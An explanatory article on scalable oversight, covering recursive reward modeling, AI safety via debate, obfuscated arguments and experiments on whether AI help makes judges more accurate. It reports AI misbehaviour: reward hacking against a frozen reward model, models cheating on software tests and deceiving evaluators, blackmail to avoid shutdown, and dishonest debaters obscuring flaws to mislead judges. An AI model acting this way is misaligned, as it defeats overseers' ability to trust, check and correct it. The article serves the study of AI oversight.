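# Recursive reward modeling and debate: judging AI work that people cannot check

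## Recursive reward modeling and the problem it answers

Recursive reward modeling is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge unaided. A person trains an AI assistant on an easier task, uses it to help evaluate a more capable system, and may then use that system as the next assistant. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, set out the method in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). The same year, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers now group both proposals under scalable oversight, the effort to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisor could not check alone.

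Much of AI training depends on judgments, such as which of two answers is better or whether a program does what the user asked. In a game, the score provides the judgment. Writing software or running a business has no score, so a person has to judge the work, and a person can fail at this for several reasons. The work may be too technical. Leike and colleagues mention x86 machine code, the raw instructions that a processor executes. The work may also take too long to check, as with a summary of a novel, which nobody can properly grade without having read the novel. Finally, its effects may not have happened yet. The paper lists "delayed effects" among the obstacles and gives the example of introducing a new gene into an existing ecosystem.

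The same help will not remove all of these obstacles. An expert with enough time could work through the machine code, and a patient reader could finish the novel. But no expert can observe today how the gene will have affected the ecosystem in twenty years, so anyone evaluating its release now has to judge a forecast.

### Reward models and reward hacking

The method builds on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. Reward modeling supplies that number where no game score exists. A person looks at samples of the system's behaviour and, in a common arrangement, picks the better of two. A second AI model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It gives each sample a score r, and the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a person would prefer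 sample a to sample b:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The reward model then scores the system's further attempts in the person's place, and training pushes the system towards higher scores.

Reward modeling saves people a lot of work. A system may need weeks of play to learn a single Atari game, and nobody could comment on every move. It also lets people train systems to do things that they cannot do themselves, because the user only has to recognise a good result. The learning algorithm works out which earlier actions led to that result.

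A reward model only approximates what people want, but training searches for whatever scores highest. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Leike and colleagues reproduce a clear case from Atari games, in which the experimenters froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Over time, the agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed. The experimenters could see the collapse only because Atari games have their own score. On a task without one, they would have seen only the rising score from the reward model.

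The usual remedy is to keep collecting feedback during training, so that the user can spot the exploit and correct the reward model. Leike and colleagues still call the problem "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". The remedy also works only if the user can recognise bad work. If the user cannot, their mistakes pass into the reward model and training favours work that looks good to them whether or not it is, which recursion is meant to prevent.

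### The procedure

In step 1, the user trains an agent A1 by ordinary reward modeling, on tasks that a person can judge without help. In each later step k, the agent A(k−1) helps the user evaluate the results of a new agent, Ak, while Ak is in training. A(k−1) might summarise large amounts of data, look up background information, interpret what goes on inside Ak, or solve a smaller problem that the user has split off. The user still gives the verdict, and the reward model for Ak learns from these assisted verdicts. The scheme can work only if helping to evaluate Ak's results is a simpler and narrower task than the one Ak is doing. Leike and colleagues describe the agents as a sequence for clarity, but they expect that training them jointly may work better in practice and allow that all of them may be copies of one model.

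Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a series of experiments and writes a research paper. A user who wants to reward good papers would have to check the experiments and know the field. So the user first trains a reviewing agent to assess whether the experiments were performed correctly, whether the paper is clear, interesting and novel, and whether the text accurately reflects the results. Suppose the reviewer reports that a table in the paper disagrees with the experimental logs. The user may never have found the discrepancy, but can compare the two to see whether it is real. The user grades the paper with the help of such reports, and the grades are used to train the research agent. Leike and colleagues think this is feasible because peer review already works in a similar way, and judging an excellent paper is often much easier than writing one, which takes expertise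 and hard work.

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) described a programming case with more levels, in which one model writes an entire code base and a second model looks for bugs in it. If the second model names a line and an input on which the program fails, a person can verify the claim. But sometimes only a complicated test case can prove that the bug exists, and then the person needs another assistant to look for errors in the test case.

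A reviewing agent can thus help with work that is too technical or too long for people to check, but it helps much less when the work's value only becomes clear later. Part of a research paper's value lies in whether other groups can replicate the finding and build on it, and a review written on the day of submission can only predict that. Separately from recursion, Leike and colleagues suggest that an agent that has learned a predictive model of its environment could use the model to ask the user about outcomes that have not yet occurred. The user would then be judging a simulated future, so the verdict could be no better than the simulation. Leike and colleagues warn that generated scenarios of situations the agent has never visited may omit important details or be incomprehensible to people.

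### Two assumptions and an argument by induction

The proposal rests on two stated assumptions. The first is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. In support, Leike and colleagues point out that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning has done well with other concepts nobody can define exactly, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog.

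The second assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. For example, a customer can choose between smartphones without being able to build one. Complexity theory offers a formal analogy, which debate relies on even more heavily. Checking a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as finding it, although Leike and colleagues argue that evaluation becomes the easier task again once the user also demands an explanation. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) extends the assumption to critiques, claiming that criticising a critique is easier than writing the original critique, and reports support for this from experiments with human and AI evaluators. Evaluation may have little or no advantage in economic policy, because most of a policy's effects come late and are mixed with the effects of everything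 else. In the 2023 talk, Leike doubted that anyone has a good system for working out which policies are good.

If both assumptions hold, every agent in the chain can be shown to behave as the user intends by induction, the method mathematicians use to prove a statement for all whole numbers. A1 behaves as intended because the user could judge its work directly. If A(k−1) behaves as intended, the user can reliably judge Ak with help from A(k−1), so Ak will behave as intended too.

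Unlike a mathematical induction, however, training loses some reliability at each step. If each level independently had a 95% chance of preserving good behaviour, ten levels would all succeed only about 60% of the time. Leike and colleagues therefore say that their argument holds if reward modeling produces aligned agents in the first place and if the accumulation of errors can be bounded. They caution that success is not guaranteed and that the paper is not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. They present it as a research direction, a set of questions whose answers would show whether the approach can scale. They also leave aside the question of whose intentions an AI system should follow.

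### Errors that travel upwards

Leike and colleagues consider it an important open question whether small mistakes by A(k−1) cause larger ones in the training of Ak. They suggest that training might dampen errors, for instance by using several assistants instead of one, or by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) partly defends recursion in a related setting, where a model splits up its own reasoning rather than evaluating another system. It points out that a single mistake can also spoil one long unbroken chain of reasoning, while recursion at least discards the working of each subtask once the subtask returns its answer, so mistakes in that working cannot contaminate other parts. This is a fair point about reasoning, but it applies only partly to oversight, because a wrong answer still passes to the next level, and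 the judge in recursive evaluation relies on that answer.

The best early test was OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The books in the training set averaged over 100,000 words. A fixed procedure cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. At the higher levels, human labellers could compare two candidate summaries by reading the shorter summaries beneath them instead of the book. Collecting the same data from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

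The team chose 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for the model to have seen, and paid two people to read each one and rate the summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received 6 points out of 7, and more than 15% received 5, scores that some human-written summaries also received. The model's average score was still well below the average for human-written summaries. Its whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step of the process, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating from one step to the next.

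Errors could get past the labellers because they judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, and above the lowest level, a model had written that text. If a false statement entered at the bottom and the next summary repeated it, the labeller had no reason to object. More training at the higher levels did not correct this. Models trained on the full tree of summaries did no better than models trained on only the first small branch of it, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before. GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and current models can read a novel in one go, so the scores are out of date, but the way the errors got past the labellers does not depend on the size of the model.

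Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on a chain of overseers. In their scheme a trusted weaker model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is a product:

p(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Adding steps narrows the ability gap at each step but also adds a place where the chain can break. To estimate each step's chance of success, the team had language models play oversight games against one another and fitted curves to the results. They measured ability in Elo points, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. With a 400-point gap between the first overseer and the final system, they estimated that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time, compared with 50%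 for a judge who picks sides at random. Across the games, success generally fell further as the overseen system grew stronger.

These are projections, because Engels and colleagues tested only single steps of oversight and calculated the longer chains from the fitted curves, treating the steps as independent. They acknowledge that in practice errors at different steps might compound or weaken one another. They also prompted models to act as opponents, though training them to do so would have been more realistic. The result is therefore weak evidence about any particular chain, but it counts against the idea that adding levels of oversight will by itself keep pace with stronger systems.

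### What the evaluation leaves out

When a user splits an evaluation into parts, the parts also have to cover everything that matters, because training may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. In the research example, suppose the reviewing agent checks every reported experiment but nobody checks how many went unreported. An agent that runs forty experiments and reports only the luckiest result will then be rated very highly.

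Leike and colleagues hope that recursion can help here too. One agent could propose a way to divide up the evaluation, and another could criticise the proposal by naming aspects it omits. Alternatively, later real-world results could show whether the division was good. This second suggestion is sound when results come quickly, but when they come late, it requires the same missing information that caused the problem.

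The book summaries suggest that some tasks are hard to divide, however carefully one lists the parts. In a mystery, a detail from an early chapter may become important only at the end. Growing love or resentment may show in dozens of small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand for a dance, but the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues thought that a learned way of dividing the text might help with some of these failures but probably not all. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a small model separate training signals for decomposing a task, solving the subtasks and evaluating them. This improved its results on two synthetic benchmarks, but the researchers had to anchor the evaluation to verified outcomes.

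### Long-term strategies

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) raises a different worry, about what a system learns when its reward depends on results. An overseer who rewards each action according to how sensible it looks at the time gives a system little reason to plan far ahead. Recursive reward modeling can reward the eventual outcome, so it can teach long-term strategies that immediate approval would never reinforce. Hubinger considers this an advantage for performance but also a danger, because a highly rewarded strategy may not be one that anybody wanted. If the models at different levels come to value the final output differently, they might "jockey for control of the tree", meaning the full structure of people and models. Hubinger calls it "a very open question" whether that structure would be aligned.

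Leike and colleagues agreed that the short-sighted alternative might avoid some dangerous incentives, but said it would require the user to know which actions lead to good results and leave the user responsible for avoiding harmful long-term consequences. This is a poor tradeoff for work whose effects appear late, because the user can't foresee them.

Results from later models partly answer Hubinger's argument. In *Alignment is not solved*, written at the AI company Anthropic, Leike (2026) recalls that some of the first models trained with heavy reinforcement learning cheated on software tests, and some deceived evaluators. Anthropic measures misbehaviour with an AI auditor that tries to provoke it and a separate model that grades the result, and newer models did much better on this measure over the course of 2025. Harmful behaviour by models acting as agents, such as blackmail to prevent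 their own shutdown, fell to nearly zero in these tests after fairly simple additions to the training data. Leike takes this as solid evidence that developers can manage such problems while they scale up reinforcement learning, and it does count against the more pessimistic readings of Hubinger's argument. But Leike also describes the present as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce, so the improvement comes from tasks on which nobody yet needs a chain of assistants.

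### Leike's later view of recursion

Leike has grown more optimistic about alignment, but that optimism depends less on recursion than it did in 2018. In the 2023 talk, Leike already conceded that it very quickly becomes hard to know when to trust the assistant. A system might even recognise that a task is beyond its current overseers and conclude that it can do as it likes. Leike did not know how to rule this out.

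By January 2026, Anthropic had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", those with no crisp standard of success, despite devoting much of its 2025 work on scalable oversight to them. Leike's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had reliable labels did not benefit from extra reasoning, so its techniques had nothing to improve. *Alignment is not solved* proposes the nearer goal of building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they have reason to trust. That model could then work out how to align more powerful systems. Human researchers could still check its work, since it would be working at their level and in their field. This plan makes a tall hierarchy of evaluators less urgent.

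Scalable oversight is still necessary. Leike (2026) wrote on X in April that most alignment research is not crisp and takes research taste to evaluate, and gave this as the reason for setting Anthropic's automated researchers to work on scalable oversight. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same difficulty as an objection. It argues that agents would have to perform fuzzy, hard-to-supervise tasks reliably, and that scalable oversight, one of the two leading ways to train them to do so, faces new problems in that setting.

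Jacob Pfau, who works on scalable oversight, makes this objection more specific. In *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, Pfau argues that fuzzy judgement enters every decision about how to structure code, what to plot and which patterns to flag, so nobody can audit it as a separate stage of research, and there are too many of these decisions to check them all twice. In a comment on Leike's post, Pfau adds that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas closely related models tend to make the same ones. This matters for the 2018 proposal, which allows every agent in the chain to be a copy of a single model and uses groups of assistants to reduce errors. If A(k−1) shares the blind spots of Ak, adding more copies of it will not reveal them.

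## Debate: the game, its proofs and their limits

In recursive reward modeling, a person can miss an error because the assistant missed it too. Debate sets a second AI system against the first and rewards it for exposing such errors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game with a human judge and two debaters, Alice and Bob.

Both debaters see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters choose their own answers, so both may give the same one, and neither has to defend a falsehood.

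Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening early might have chosen Bali without thinking of the passport, or Alaska without knowing about the expedited service. The debate should end only when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Most facts about either place never come up, because each debater only has to rebut the opponent's last point.

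Debate is mainly a way of training AI systems. The verdicts supply the reward, and after training a debater can answer the question without playing the rest of the game. A system trained against an able opponent should open with an answer that would survive the opponent's attack. People do not have to judge every training debate, since a reward model can judge in their place.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie in this game than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues present this as something to test in each setting. If it is true, a debater who lies will lose to one who points out the lie, and honesty becomes the best strategy for both. Training still has to reach that strategy and stay there. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters become honest and lose the skill of catching lies, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while.

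### Checking a long calculation with one addition

A debate follows only the line of argument on which the debaters disagree, so a judge can use it to check a calculation that is too long to read. For example, a stock of 100 units that grows by 10 units a month for 16 months will end at 260, but Alice claims 270.

Alice must now state the figure for month 8. If she gives the true figure, 180, then her second half is wrong, because eight months add 80 and she needs 90. If she says 190, her first half is wrong. Whatever she says, at least one half contains an error, and Bob picks it. Alice then states the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the procedure until the dispute covers a single month. If she gives the true midpoint every time, the debate runs like this:

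| Halving | Alice's midpoint | Stretch that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 8: 180 | Months 8 to 16, from 180 to 270 |
| 2 | Month 12: 220 | Months 12 to 16, from 220 to 270 |
| 3 | Month 14: 240 | Months 14 to 16, from 240 to 270 |
| 4 | Month 15: 250 | Months 15 to 16, from 250 to 270 |

The judge only has to check whether 250 plus 10 makes 270. Each halving doubles the length of the calculation a debate can cover, so 20 halvings cover about a million steps. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the prime numbers below some large number. In that case, the judge's final check is whether one number is prime. They also apply the procedure to simulations that follow a known rule.

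Bob has to be able to do the calculation himself, because he needs to know which half is wrong. The judge also has to know the rule exactly. If Alice spread her lie evenly, so that every month added 10.625 units, a judge who knew the exact rule would still catch her. But spread over a million months, the same lie would come to about a hundred-thousandth of a unit per month, and a judge with only a rough idea of monthly growth would miss it.

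### P, NP and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues generalize this using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory they require. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in reasonable time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in reasonable time. For example, a very large sudoku may take extremely long to solve, but a completed grid is quick to check.

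Now let the judge be a computer program H that is limited to reasonable time. Without help, it can answer the questions in P. If one AI system proposes a solution x and the program checks it, the pair can handle NP. If a second system may then reply with an objection y, the answer to question q is "yes" when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

In words, Alice has a claim to which Bob has no successful reply. This appears to cover more kinds of question than NP does, and each extra round extends the range again. When the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, perfect play can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. An amateur who cannot tell which opening move is best can still watch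 two masters play the game out and count the score.

Leike and colleagues borrow the lower part of this analogy when they assume that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Irving and colleagues point out that the upper part, PSPACE, can also be defined by recursion. They match that definition to amplification, a related method in which a person answers a hard question by combining an AI system's answers to smaller ones. A stack of assistants that help evaluate one another has much the same structure.

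Nobody has proved that NP is larger than P. If they are equal, the judge could, in principle, work out alone anything that a debate with a fixed number of rounds could settle.

The theorem supports debate less strongly than it may seem to, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who applies a fixed procedure without error. Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that, in theory, the judge's limits need not limit what the debaters can learn.

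### When the future depends on chance

The halving method needs a deterministic process, one in which each state determines the next. It fails for most late outcomes because they depend partly on chance.

Suppose a fair coin is flipped each month, and the stock grows by 20 units on heads and not at all on tails. On average it still reaches 260. Alice, however, presents a future in which the coin lands heads all sixteen times and the stock reaches 420. Bob can send the judge to any month, but the judge will find only that the coin landed heads, which is plausible. Yet the chance of sixteen heads is only 1 in 65,536, while the chance of exactly eight is about one in five.

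Here Bob could ask the judge to count the heads. Irving and colleagues consider this kind of reply, in which the honest debater points to a quantity that develops implausibly, but they doubt that such a quantity exists in every case. Bob could also present a different future that is just as plausible step by step, but a dishonest Bob could do the same to discredit a reasonable forecast. The theorem would still hold if all the random numbers were fixed in advance, but the debaters would then have to predict one particular run of a possibly chaotic process, which they probably could not learn to do. The 2018 paper leaves the problem open.

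It also concedes that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. The same problem arises with an outcome twenty years away. The debaters can argue about how likely it is, but neither can show it to the judge before the verdict. Nobody may know the answer, and Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who says so and can defend it. Debate becomes useless if that defence succeeds too easily, because every hard question will go unanswered. If it succeeds too rarely, the debates will keep producing confident answers, and the judge may never notice the problem.

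### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, found a way to handle chance. In their protocol, Alice works through the whole process step by step, but she states only a probability at each step and no longer chooses how the random events turn out. She and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol keeps only the fractional part of their sum. The result is random even if only one of them actually picks at random, so neither can control it alone. The event happens if the result is at or below Alice's stated probability.

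In the coin example, Alice would state a probability of one half each month, and the joint draw would decide between heads and tails, so she could no longer arrange sixteen heads. If she stated 90%, Bob could stop the debate at that month, and the judge would test the disputed probability by sampling.

The same steps work when the uncertainty is about human opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters whether they see the flaw. Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to three quarters.

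An honest debater can win this game with a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Under the theorem, a true claim has at least a 60% chance of being accepted in a single debate, and a false one has at most a 40% chance. Repeating the debate and taking a majority vote widens the gap. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument, as long as small errors in the individual probabilities cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. The team also checked a version of the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Unlike in the 2018 design, the debate continues when the system is in use, without human feedback, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

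The drawback is that Alice must write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge, even though the judge will look at very few of them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. The system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the original game, the debate could focus on one function and leave the rest unexplained.

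Debate also has difficulty with outcomes that arrive late. To test a stated probability, the judge has to sample the event many times. That is easy with a coin and feasible with a panel of raters, but nobody can release a new gene into the same ecosystem a hundred times and wait twenty years for each result. The judge would have to sample people's opinions about the ecosystem instead, so the protocol could at best check Alice's probability against what informed people would forecast.

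### Obfuscated arguments

Even without chance, Bob has to know where Alice's error is. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found out how much depends on this when they tested debate with people arguing over physics problems. The judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument without knowing the answer. At first the dishonest debaters won by evading questions or by using words ambiguously. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop each trick. To deal with ambiguity, for example, they let a debater question a copy of the opponent that had not seen where the debate went next. (With human debaters, a teammate played the copy.)

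Then they ran into a trick they could not stop. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many steps, only a few of them false, so that neither side can tell which steps are false. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice supports a false answer with 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false. Bob knows from his own reasoning that her answer is wrong, but not where the mistake is. If he picks a subclaim at random, he has a 1% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge examines a true statement and concludes that Alice was right.

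The judge cannot just distrust long arguments, because an honest Alice may also need 100 subclaims, all true, and a dishonest Bob can say that one must be false but that he cannot tell which. To the judge, this debate looks almost identical to the one in which Alice is dishonest. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano worked through, the debaters' largest disagreement over any single step was between about 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

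Constructing such an argument takes no special insight. The dishonest debater picks a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything. Barnes and Christiano report that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. Geoffrey Irving and others had foreseen the problem in theory, but the experiments showed that it also arises in ordinary language, between people who are not trying to construct a mathematical counterexample.

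This casts doubt on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because noticing that an argument is wrong can be much easier than finding the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hope for debate had been "overly optimistic". An expert's long experience may justify 90% confidence in a claim, even if the expert cannot write an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step.

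### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented a protocol that no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns them probabilities. Alice must then pick a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They split that subclaim in turn, and the protocol checks whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with his old one. At the lowest level, the judge rules on a subclaim directly. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error and on whether she named its direction correctly.

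In the example of 100 subclaims with one hidden falsehood, Bob can now say that exactly one is false and that each has a 99% chance of being true. This lets him reject Alice's conclusion without locating the flaw. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that Bob's figure is too low, she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases where the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 in the one where it is false, so on average she gains nothing. She could beat Bob only if she knew more than he did about where the flaw was.

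Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under this protocol, an honest Alice can secure a positive average reward against any Bob if she can answer all her own subclaims and has a sufficiently robust argument. They also prove that if Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward and takes only moderately more computation than hers, even if neither of them can find the flaw. Both guarantees concern the rewards used in training, so the judge may still get an individual question wrong. The second guarantee also shows only that such a strategy exists. The proof constructs it using the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find it some other way. And because the bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims he considers at once, a real debate would have to arrange the hundred subclaims in several levels of a few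 each.

The paper calls its condition about robust arguments stability. An early version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The revision of July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and repaired the theorem.

In the corrected version, a number ρ measures how fragile an argument is. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. A few bad studies would not overturn that claim, and its ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of its 100 subclaims to be true, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 100% chance of error in the conclusion.

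A correct argument of this fragile kind will usually lose. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true, and a dishonest Bob insists that exactly one is false. He again gives each 99%, so he is only one percentage point off wherever Alice looks, and she earns very little by correcting him. Bob's figures would be the same if there were a real hidden flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to err on the side of safety, so the protocol rejects the argument in both cases. Alice can still win if she finds a sturdier argument for the same answer. In the software example, she might supply so many tests that her case survives Bob's doubts about any one of them.

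Many long-term plans are probably fragile in this sense, though the paper does not show this. If a ten-year plan works only when each stage succeeds and prepares the next, a small doubt about every stage is enough for the protocol to reject it, even if the plan is sound. A plan with fallbacks at each stage would do better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might treat exact and fuzzy claims separately, with machine-checked proofs for mathematical steps and debate for the rest. That would help less with a long plan, whose stages can be both uncertain and essential.

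### Irving's view in 2026

Irving, who now works on alignment at the research organisation Resolution, said of obfuscated arguments that "we don't have a good solution to this problem" in an interview with Tom Reed for 80,000 Hours, recorded on June 29, 2026. The revised paper of the following month likewise claims only to mitigate the problem. Irving also thinks it could affect any method in which models help to supervise stronger models, including amplification. A system that is good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence against it may win because nobody produces the counterevidence.

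Irving also pointed out that people can debate for hours and exchange dozens of points, but current models manage only a couple of turns before their accuracy decays. We can therefore learn little from experiments with these models about the long exchanges on which the 2018 theorem relies. Irving still considers scalable oversight one of the most promising approaches, but only when combined with research on how models learn and on the personas they acquire in training.

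## Whether AI help makes judges more accurate

Recursive reward modeling and debate both assume that help from a stronger system makes a weaker judge more accurate. Researchers can test this without training anything. They pick questions whose answers they already know, have a judge answer them with and without help, and count the correct answers in each case.

### Sandwiching

Testing whether AI help makes judges more accurate requires a judge who cannot do the task alone and an experimenter who can still check the result. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which uses a task that an AI model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only check how well they did at the end. This puts the non-experts in the position everyone will be in once AI systems outperform experts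 too.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), replacing the experts with published answer keys. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with an AI assistant and a different 100 without it. They could chat freely with the assistant, which often made mistakes.

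| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone because the participants learned when to believe it. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic. For questions about the stories, they asked it to quote the passage that contained the answer, which they could find and read for themselves.

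The experiment was small, and its design somewhat favored the method. Bowman and colleagues hired ten people but left out the best performer on each task, because those two had scored 84% and 89% unaided, well above the model. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which a real overseer would not. Even so, when their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was correct on only 81% of exam questions and 88% of story questions. Bowman and colleagues concluded that plain conversation with a model is not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions.

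Other researchers gave people written criticism instead of a conversation. Saunders and colleagues, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues, in *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (2024), found the same for model-written code, although AI critics also report problems that do not exist.

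### Debates over hidden evidence

The first test of debate, by Irving and colleagues in 2018, used images of handwritten digits instead of language. The judge was a small program that saw only a few pixels of each image. Two debaters saw the whole image, argued for different digits, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six pixels picked at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the six pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not falsify them, so the experiment left out most of what makes lying possible in an ordinary argument.

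In two early experiments on debates in words, from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer QuALITY questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with questions from the same collection in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software verified as genuine. The judge could question both sides and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

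To measure what the opponent contributed, Michael and colleagues also ran consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge unopposed. They assigned the adviser's answer at random, so it was wrong half the time. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues thought debate had worked this time because the judge could ask questions, could continue the debate for as long as they wanted, and could not read any of the story.

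They also expected debate's lead to grow as debaters became more skilled. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence, and a better debater would make that mistake less often. Better advisers would also mislead judges more often in consultancy, where the adviser had obscured the evidence in 52% of the failures. However, when GPT-4 argued in place of people, judges did equally well with debate and consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might not yet argue or deceive as well as a person.

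Khan and colleagues supported this expectation in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (2024). They had strong language models debate QuALITY questions before judges who could not see the story, some of them people and some weaker models. Debate helped both kinds of judge, and people reached accuracies of up to 88%. Judges also became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, as we would expect if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

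### When the judge can see everything

The QuALITY results may show only that debaters are good at finding quotations. The story is hidden from the judge, so a quotation gives the judge new information, and debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the story themselves. A person who supervises an AI programmer usually has a different problem, because they can see the whole program but cannot tell whether it works.

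*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate and consultancy with a judge answering alone. Weaker language models judged stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic, questions about images, and questions about texts hidden from the judge. When nothing was hidden, debate was not consistently more accurate than the judge alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or when the judge and debaters were the same model.

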